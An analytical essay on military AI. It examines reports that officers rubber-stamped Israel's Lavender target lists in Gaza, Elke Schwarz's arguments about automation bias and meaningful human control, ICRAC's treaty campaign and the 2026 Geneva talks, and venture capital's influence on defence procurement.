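According to +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), the army trained the Lavender system on data about known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. The system looked for the same features in surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million people and gave almost everyone a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. At its peak, it marked 37,000 people as suspected militants. The commander of Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit, had published a guide to building such a machine in 2021. His examples of suspicious features included sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every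 few months and often changing address.

About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a sample of several hundred names by hand and found that Lavender was right about 90% of them. The army then let officers adopt Lavender's lists without examining the intelligence behind each name. One senior officer, whom the magazine calls B., said he spent about 20 seconds on each person, just long enough to check that the target was a man, since the armed groups have no women. He said he had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". A second program, called Where's Daddy?, alerted officers when a targeted man entered his family's home, so that the air force could bomb it.

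At 20 seconds each, one person could have checked all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or roughly five working weeks. But checking whether a target was male would have caught few of Lavender's mistakes at any speed. According to B., most of them arose when a Hamas member had given his phone to a son, an older brother or some other man.

The 90% figure is less reliable than it looks. If it held for the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people on it were wrongly included. But officers lowered the threshold on days when they ran short of targets, which added people with weaker evidence against them. The training data also included civil defence workers, according to a source who had worked with the data science team. Some of the people the army counted as correctly identified may therefore never have fought.

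The Israel Defense Forces reject this account. In a response to the Guardian, the IDF called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence. It said analysts must independently verify that each target is lawful, and commanders assess the expected harm to civilians from each strike. It also denied using AI to predict whether a person is a terrorist. That denial is hard to reconcile with a 2023 lecture, obtained by +972 Magazine, in which the head of Unit 8200's AI centre described a system that finds "dangerous people" by their likeness to known militants, ranks the results and applies a threshold. He said the army had used it in Gaza in 2021.

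The lecture does not show how officers behaved after October 2023. The main evidence for that is the accounts of the six officers, and RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* points out that outsiders cannot fully test such claims unless the IDF opens its systems to them. Both sides could be partly right, since an army's directive can require independent checks that some officers skip.

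### More targets

Before the public knew of Lavender, Renic and Schwarz (2023) argued in *Inhuman-in-the-loop* that the presence of a human in the loop is a misplaced comfort. They were writing about the Gospel, an Israeli system that proposes buildings as targets. Operators are unlikely to know what data the system uses, how engineers measured its success or what the latest update changed. Under time pressure, they also tend to prefer acting to not acting. Renic and Schwarz concluded that "target expansion, not refinement, is the point and outcome of such systems". Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) later quoted this line in discussing Lavender. The line fits Lavender even better, because officers using that system lowered the threshold for targets when they ran out of names.

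In her April 2024 article, Schwarz adds that ideas such as collateral damage, which should restrain violence, instead enable more of it. The testimony supports this, since a rule against excessive harm had become an allowance for civilian deaths. Two officers said that the army allowed 15 or 20 such deaths for each junior militant, and sources said that nobody weighed the individual case.

Schwarz is less exact when she writes that one of Lavender's key equations seems to have been "male equals militant". In the +972 report, the software picked people on other grounds, and a human then checked that the target was male. Schwarz's version understates how weak the human check was, since on the officers' account it was cruder than the software it should have corrected.

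### Shame, trust and practice

*Silicon Valley Goes to War* gives Schwarz's fullest explanation of why a trained officer would act as a rubber stamp. It begins with Günther Anders, a German philosopher who was once married to Arendt. Anders thought that modern people suffer from "Promethean shame", a sense of inferiority that comes from measuring themselves against machines. Engineers can repair a machine and keep improving it, while humans are born with limited abilities and later decay. People who feel this shame hand over decisions with some relief. Anders called computers "electronic conscience automatons", which take over responsibility while the human stands aside and washes his hands.

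The book by the commander of Unit 8200 seems to fit Anders's idea of shame. He calls human staff a "bottleneck" because, however many people an army assigns to the work, they cannot produce enough targets in a day. B., an officer, expresses relief at relying on a machine. He trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier, and said: "The machine did it coldly. And that made it easier." But Arkin could cite the same officer, since distrust of a grieving soldier is a respectable reason for using a machine and need not involve shame.

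One explanation for the weakening of human judgement is automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's answer without looking for evidence against it. Schwarz takes the idea from the engineer Missy Cummings, who wrote in 2004 that time pressure can make the bias worse. Schwarz adds that screen design may also play a part. Phone users learn to expect and respond to prompts such as red badges, and she thinks operators may learn to respond to military interfaces in the same way. She admits that there is too little research on military interfaces, so this part of her case is an inference from commercial ones.

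Research on attention also suggests that better software could make the human check worse. The blogger Vivian Voss describes an experiment that Jeremy Wolfe reported in *Nature* in 2005, in which trained observers searched the same images for things that were either common or rare. They missed about 7% of the common ones and 30% or more of the rare ones, even when the researchers had told them about the effect. This was a failure of attention, not automation bias. But an officer who checks a list that is right nine times in ten is also looking for something fairly uncommon, and better software would make the remaining mistakes rarer still.

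Moral de-skilling differs from automation bias, which is the tendency to rely too much on a computer while using it. People who have been de-skilled have lost an ability and would still lack it without the computer. Cummings lists skill degradation among the drawbacks of automation, and Schwarz extends this to the skill of ethical thinking. She draws on David Whetham, a specialist in military ethics, who uses the phrase "ethical muscle memory" for the idea that people find it easier to do right in a situation they have thought through before.

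Such a habit could plausibly fade without use, but evidence of over-reliance cannot establish that it does. A better test would give the same hard cases, without software, to officers who had spent months approving a machine's proposals and to similar officers who had not.

If anything, the Lavender testimony is evidence against a lasting loss of judgement. One officer added about 1,200 people to the home-tracking system on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen. "In retrospect, it seems like a serious decision I made," he told +972. He apparently did not see it that way at the time, which supports Schwarz, but he could judge it later, so he had not lost the ability. However, officers who choose to talk to journalists are hardly typical.

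### Taking responsibility

An army can assign responsibility to the same officer by recording who approved each strike, but Schwarz also wants the officer to take responsibility. In the 2021 article, she asks who can "feel" the weight of a wrongful act. In her view, a moral agent has to feel the weight of a decision and have the courage to answer for it.

Schwarz (2026), in *The Ethics of Responsibility in a World of Military AI*, traces the word "responsibility" to the Latin for pledging something in return. Being responsible means answering to other people, including everyone affected by the use of force, considered as humans and not as data points. She thinks work on "responsible AI" misses this relation because it concentrates on legal compliance. The officer who added 1,200 names had authority over the decision when he made it, but he seems to have taken responsibility for it only in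 retrospect.

But feeling is an odd thing to rely on in targeting. The family of someone killed by mistake may care more about an inquiry, compensation and punishment than about what the officer felt, and those require only knowing who approved the strike. Officers in the Israeli target rooms also had strong feelings, although Schwarz describes the killing as "dispassionate". B. remembered a "painful and vindictive" atmosphere after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, and another officer saw an element of revenge in the policy on civilian deaths. Their feelings were mostly for their own dead, whereas Schwarz is asking them to feel something for the people on the list, which they have little chance to do in a 20-second check.

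### Meaningful human control

If approval can be this minimal, a rule that only requires a human in the loop is too weak. Many critics therefore call for meaningful human control, a disputed standard under which people must have enough understanding, time and power over an attack to be answerable for it. The Economist's *AI and Gaza* recalls a 2016 warning by Heather Roff and Richard Moyes that someone who presses a "fire" button because a computer indicates it, without understanding the situation, is not exercising human control.

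Schwarz doubts that people can meet the standard. Her 2018 post for the International Committee of the Red Cross, whose title includes the phrase "The (im)possibility of meaningful human control", concerns autonomous weapons. The 2021 article also covers systems that only recommend targets. Users cannot follow how a neural network reaches its result, and sometimes its engineers cannot either. Operators know the battlefield mainly through the system whose advice they are supposed to judge. Much of that system's value lies in its speed, and Schwarz quotes Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, who warned in 1960 about machines that act too fast for people to intervene.

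Schwarz grants that training might overcome automation bias for a particular system, but thinks AI's complexity makes this much harder. In 2023, she and Renic wrote that operators would need to understand a system's parameters, its weaknesses and how it changes, which is demanding but not impossible.

On the officers' account, the use of Lavender failed every part of the standard. They did not have to look at the evidence, they spent 20 seconds on each name, and the army asked them to treat the output more or less as an order. An army could instead show analysts the raw intelligence, give them an hour for each name and reward them for rejecting mistaken ones, but it would lose much of the speed it wanted from the software. Schwarz's doubt is most convincing as a prediction that few armies will accept that loss.

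Rules about military AI still often draw the line at full autonomy. In 2026, Anthropic, whose model Claude has powered Maven's language functions, refused to drop contract terms that barred the Pentagon from using Claude in fully autonomous lethal weapons, and the Pentagon declared the company a supply chain risk. Opinio Juris' *Beyond Anthropic’s Red Line* (2026) argues that systems that only advise can undermine judgement in a similar way, because some reduce the human's part to "nominal input".

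### The commanders' share

Commanders caused much of what went wrong with Lavender, and a defender of the software could reasonably blame them. After 7 October, the army decided to treat every member of Hamas's military wing as a target, regardless of rank. It turned to Lavender because the list had become too long to check by hand. People then lowered the threshold, cut the check to a single question and set how many civilian deaths were acceptable. According to the officers, the army later stopped marking junior militants in bulk for attacks on their homes, partly because of American pressure, so it was evidently able to stop when it chose to.

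Schwarz concedes part of this when she writes that people can set a target's relevant features as strictly or as loosely as they like. Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four of the tools Israel used in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations. But commanders decided to keep using them. +972 Magazine's *Why human agency is still central to Israel’s AI-powered warfare* quotes Ben Saul, a UN special rapporteur, whose complaint is mainly about the people who rely on such systems. He said that overreliance on them gives the devastation a veneer of rationality.

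Schwarz's better reply is that the software made the policy feasible. In earlier wars, an officer had to cross-check the evidence that a man was a senior militant, find his address and find out when he was at home. This took so long that the list held only a few dozen names. The delay protected civilians, though the army had not designed it to. Some people who know the army's practices told a reporter, in an article carried by the NZ Herald, that Israel had greatly raised the number of civilian deaths it would accept, and some of them argued that automation had enabled the change.

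The objection is therefore right about blame, and it counts against any claim that targeting software must lead to killing on this scale. But the human in the loop is still not a dependable safeguard, because commanders who want more targets can loosen the threshold and shorten the check on the same day.

Firm limits on civilian deaths can still restrict attacks on the targets in such a list. Peter Gersten, a US general in the campaign against Islamic State, said that the permitted number of civilian deaths was typically zero when the target was a low-level commander, and that he needed special permission for a strike expected to kill 15. In Gaza, the army cut its allowance from 15 to five after the first week, then later raised it again. B. said that the lower limit had made attacks really difficult, because officers could not bomb a house when the whole family was at home.

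## Arms control, defence investors and her role in ICRAC

Schwarz works with the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), one of the older groups campaigning for a treaty on autonomous weapons. Campaigners have been urging governments to adopt one for more than a decade. A treaty would be harder to loosen than a limit on civilian deaths that an army sets for itself and can quickly raise.

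### What ICRAC asks for

The roboticist Noel Sharkey, the philosopher Peter Asaro and the physicist Jürgen Altmann were among those who founded ICRAC in 2009, about four years before states took up autonomous weapons at the United Nations in Geneva. Its members are academics and other experts, and it represents no government. It is separate from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which also addresses these weapons.

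ICRAC's founding mission statement proposed, for discussion, that "machines should not be allowed to make the decision to kill people". Its later Berlin Statement called it unacceptable for machines to decide on the use of force in war, and demanded that at least one person be responsible and legally accountable for every such decision. ICRAC's *The Principle of Humanity in Conflict*, a member's personal essay that the committee has not endorsed, quotes both texts and admits that the Berlin principle was new and did not have to follow from existing law. The member would exempt the automatic guns that protect ships from incoming missiles, because people could not react in time.

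The committee helped to found Stop Killer Robots, an international campaign for a treaty. It speaks at UN meetings, writes memoranda for delegates and sends submissions to the Secretary-General, though only states can make decisions. ICRAC lists Schwarz as a vice-chair and as a liaison to Stop Killer Robots, but gives no date for either appointment. In August 2018 she read out its statement on human control to the government experts meeting in Geneva. In it, ICRAC welcomed states' move away from broad phrases such as "in-the-loop", "human oversight" and "appropriate human judgement". That same year, under her own name, Schwarz published the post in which she questions whether meaningful human control is possible.

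### Geneva, November 2026

The Geneva talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which 128 countries have ratified. Its members decide by consensus, so a single country can block an agreement. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had set 2026 as the deadline for starting negotiations on autonomous weapons. Before the convention's review conference that November, seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, proposed starting them. Halfway through the week, the campaign Stop Killer Robots reported its count of supporters in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*.

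*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives a detailed account of how the text changed. Løvold is not neutral, as he works for Lex International, a group that wants a treaty. At about 2 a.m. on the Saturday, the draft still committed states to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and both were gone by 3:30 a.m. States agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

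ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that the countries have until 2028 to continue negotiating but made no commitment to binding rules. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament, called the result a "significant achievement". Schwarz called it a "damp squib outcome" that raises doubts about whether the negotiating framework is viable. Her reading is more convincing, since Russia and the United States can each veto whatever the next two years produce.

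The majority could write a treaty elsewhere, as earlier campaigns did for landmines and cluster munitions. The United States and Russia never joined those treaties and would probably stay out of this one. States could also pursue a narrower ban. ICRC's *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026), a blog post from 3 December, urges them to return to a specific prohibition on autonomous weapons that target people.

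### How a venture fund makes money

Schwarz's most distinctive contribution to this contest is her argument, in *From blitzkrieg to blitzscaling* (2025), that venture capital influences how armed forces operate as well as what they buy.

Venture capital is money for new companies that banks consider too risky. A venture firm collects it from pension funds, insurers and rich individuals and invests it in a portfolio of start-ups. The firm takes a yearly fee of 2–3% of the portfolio's value, plus 20–30% of any gains. It has 10 to 12 years to sell its stakes, on the stock market or to a larger company. Most start-ups fail or disappoint, and Schwarz cites an estimate that 6% of deals produce 60% of the returns.

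Suppose a fund puts $1 million into each of 100 start-ups and wants five times its money back, or $500 million. If six companies have to bring in 60% of that, each must return $50 million, which is 50 times what the fund paid. A company that doubles in value over ten years is a success by ordinary standards but of little use to the fund. Nobody knows in advance which six will succeed, so the fund has reason to push all 100 to grow that fast.

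The investor Reid Hoffman calls this kind of growth "blitzscaling", which means putting speed before efficiency when the outcome is uncertain. A start-up has to raise new money every 12 to 18 months, ideally at a higher valuation each time. Valuations depend on what investors expect, so a company can gain from a persuasive story about the future well before its product works.

Defence was a poor fit for this model. The Pentagon took 18 to 24 months to finalise most contracts, so a start-up might have to ask its investors for more money before it had signed its first contract. Big arms manufacturers also paid much less for start-ups than software companies did. Investors who wanted Pentagon funding therefore had to change how the department spent its money.

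### From investors to armies

Palantir sued the US Army in 2016 over a tender that it said shut it out, won the case, and later secured the contract, worth $823 million. Other companies hired people who knew the Pentagon, and more than 50 of its former officials now work for venture firms. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google and an investor in military start-ups, chaired the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence. In its 2021 report, the commission wrote that autonomous weapons could improve compliance with the law and called for "more agile" purchasing. By Schwarz's count, the report mentions China 604 times.

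She sees the results in Pentagon policy. Officials now make heavy use of purchasing agreements that bypass the normal rules and are faster but come with less oversight. Through the Replicator programme, the Pentagon set out to buy thousands of cheap autonomous drones within 18 to 24 months. A 2022 Pentagon guide to prototyping recommends "fail fast, fail cheap". In 2024 Kathleen Hicks, then deputy defense secretary, said at an event organised by the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz that "moving fast and breaking things is necessary to win wars", as long as nobody broke the law or violated the Constitution.

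This is good evidence that the Pentagon has changed how it buys things and how its officials talk, and fairly good evidence that investors helped to bring this about. It is much weaker evidence that anyone fights differently. Schwarz describes no operation that went differently because of who had financed the equipment. Part of her argument rests on resemblance. For example, the US Army named an experiment the "10X Platoon", and investors also talk in multiples of ten.

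Some of the pressure also started with governments and their armed forces. Defense Secretary Ash Carter set up the Pentagon's office for funding start-ups in 2015, and armed forces started both Maven and Lavender. In the dispute over Claude, the investor-funded company wanted limits that the Pentagon did not want. Venture capital probably speeds up such projects, but armies can want them to move quickly even without it.

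Venture investment in European defence rose by around 130% in 2025, according to Phenomenal World (2026). Schwarz has also addressed her warning to defence officials in a policy brief, *Beware the Hype*, whose intended readers include the UK Ministry of Defence.

### The case for buying faster

Her opponents have a strong case on procurement. Air University's *What exactly is venture capital* describes a US Air Force that needs the inventions of small start-ups but is a difficult customer for them. Schwarz (2024) herself, in *The (im)possibility of responsible military AI governance*, cites a suggestion that drones need updates every six to 12 weeks to remain effective, which makes the problem look worse. At that rate, a drone would need between six and 17 rounds of updates while officials spent 18 to 24 months finalising the contract.

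Schwarz draws a different lesson from the same figure. Each substantial update can damage something that worked before, so someone has to check the system again, and armies at war are reluctant to take the time. Both points can be true, because an army could sign contracts quickly and still test every update thoroughly if it treated paperwork and testing as different kinds of delay. Investors fail to separate the two when they complain about bureaucracy, as Schwarz sometimes does when she complains about speed.

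The other reply concerns deterrence. Rivals are building these weapons anyway, and if China or Russia fields cheap autonomous drones in large numbers while democracies hold back, the people living nearest the border may suffer for that restraint. Shield AI, a start-up that makes AI pilots for drones, expresses the idea in a slogan, "the greatest victory requires no war".

Schwarz answers that nobody can verify such promises, that China spends far less on its armed forces than the United States does, and that investors can profit from a plausible threat whether or not a war follows. The profit motive is a reason to check what investors say, but it does not make them wrong. Total spending is also weak evidence, because China could concentrate its forces near its own coast while American forces are spread around the world. Schwarz is more persuasive when she argues that there is no evidence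 AI will deliver swift victories. She concedes that defence might benefit from an overhaul and that some autonomy might bring an advantage in combat.

Fear of a rival's weapons can also be a reason to want a treaty that binds both sides. A government worried about Russian drones can fairly point out that Russia would not even accept the word "negotiate", but it would then have to explain why the United States also resisted binding rules.

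### "Responsible AI"

Many governments have meanwhile backed a softer aim, "responsible AI". The Netherlands and South Korea co-hosted the 2024 summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). Schwarz (2024), in *Unicorns for Uniforms*, lists industry representatives among the invitees, alongside governments, armed forces and civil society. A commission that the Dutch government launched at the first summit, in 2023, later published strategic guidance, *Responsible by Design* (2025).

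In her December 2024 post for the ICRC, Schwarz applauds such meetings but doubts that they can deliver what the phrase implies. Developers keep changing AI systems, so in her view people can see where the limits should be only once a system is in use and they are managing its risks. She also thinks that effective rules are unlikely unless governments confront the investors' interests. She argues that AI tends to spread because it works best when everything around it feeds it data. Self-driving cars, for example, would in theory work perfectly if every pedestrian carried a sensor. In war, she expects armies to move from recognising targets to "discovering" them, as software labels people suspicious when nobody had been looking for them.

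Schwarz's claim that limits always come too late is too strong. States banned blinding laser weapons in 1995, under the same convention, before those weapons were in general use. They could do so because the ban depends on the weapon's purpose, whatever technology it uses. A ban on weapons that select and attack people without human intervention would not go out of date with each software update either. If limits always came too late, ICRAC's campaign for such a ban would make little sense.

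The claim about expansion has better support in the history of Lavender, although that history also suggests that commanders can resist the temptation.

In her September 2026 essay, *The Ethics of Responsibility in a World of Military AI*, Schwarz calls "responsible AI" an "elastic moniker" and thinks that politicians can use "responsibility" to good effect without explaining what they mean by it. People who rally around the phrase may also forget that a lawful act can still be unethical. She would rather extend Arendt's question, "what are we doing?", and ask whether what we are doing now is "likely to propel us into a more violent future".

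That question would not help a procurement officer much. The 2024 post is more practical. Schwarz wants armed forces to concentrate on when and how not to use AI, and to be willing to forgo a system if nobody has tested it properly or if its risks exceed its benefits. She does not say there who would judge this or by what measure. Heller's comparison with soldiers has other faults, but it is easier to apply. Schwarz's arguments could support firmer rules. For example, a state could forbid the use of an updated system until someone independent of the manufacturer had retested it, or forbid software that proposes people as targets when no analyst already suspected them.

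### Can a sceptic campaign for human control?

Many supporters of a treaty want it to guarantee human control, but Schwarz doubts that people can exercise it. During the review conference, the ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2026) urged states to "preserve meaningful human control over the use of force". Schwarz complained that the outcome "threatens human control and human life", which is odd given her suspicion that little human control remains.

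An outright ban avoids most of the difficulty. If nobody can properly control a weapon that selects and attacks people by itself, that is a reason to forbid it, and ICRAC's Berlin principle requires no theory of how control would work. The difficulty arises when a treaty permits some weapons on condition that humans control them. If Schwarz is right about operators, a state could formally meet that condition with an officer who has 20 seconds for each target, and the treaty would then give legal cover to the arrangement she criticises.

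A treaty limited to autonomous weapons would not cover Lavender, because a person approved each name. It might even encourage armies to add a nominal approver to systems it would otherwise forbid. Schwarz writes in the 2024 post that preserving human agency is also a challenge with systems that only advise.

She could reply that the standard should be strict. Part of her doubt is about whether armies will give operators enough time and information, and a treaty could require both. ICRAC's impatience with vague phrases in 2018 fits this reply. She could then doubt that armies will exercise real control and still campaign for a rule that requires it. But the rest of her doubt is about the opacity of neural networks, which no amount of extra time would remove. A standard strict enough to satisfy her would therefore rule out most of the systems that armies want. That would effectively be a ban,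 and the Russian delegation, which would not accept the word "prohibitions", would presumably recognise it as one.
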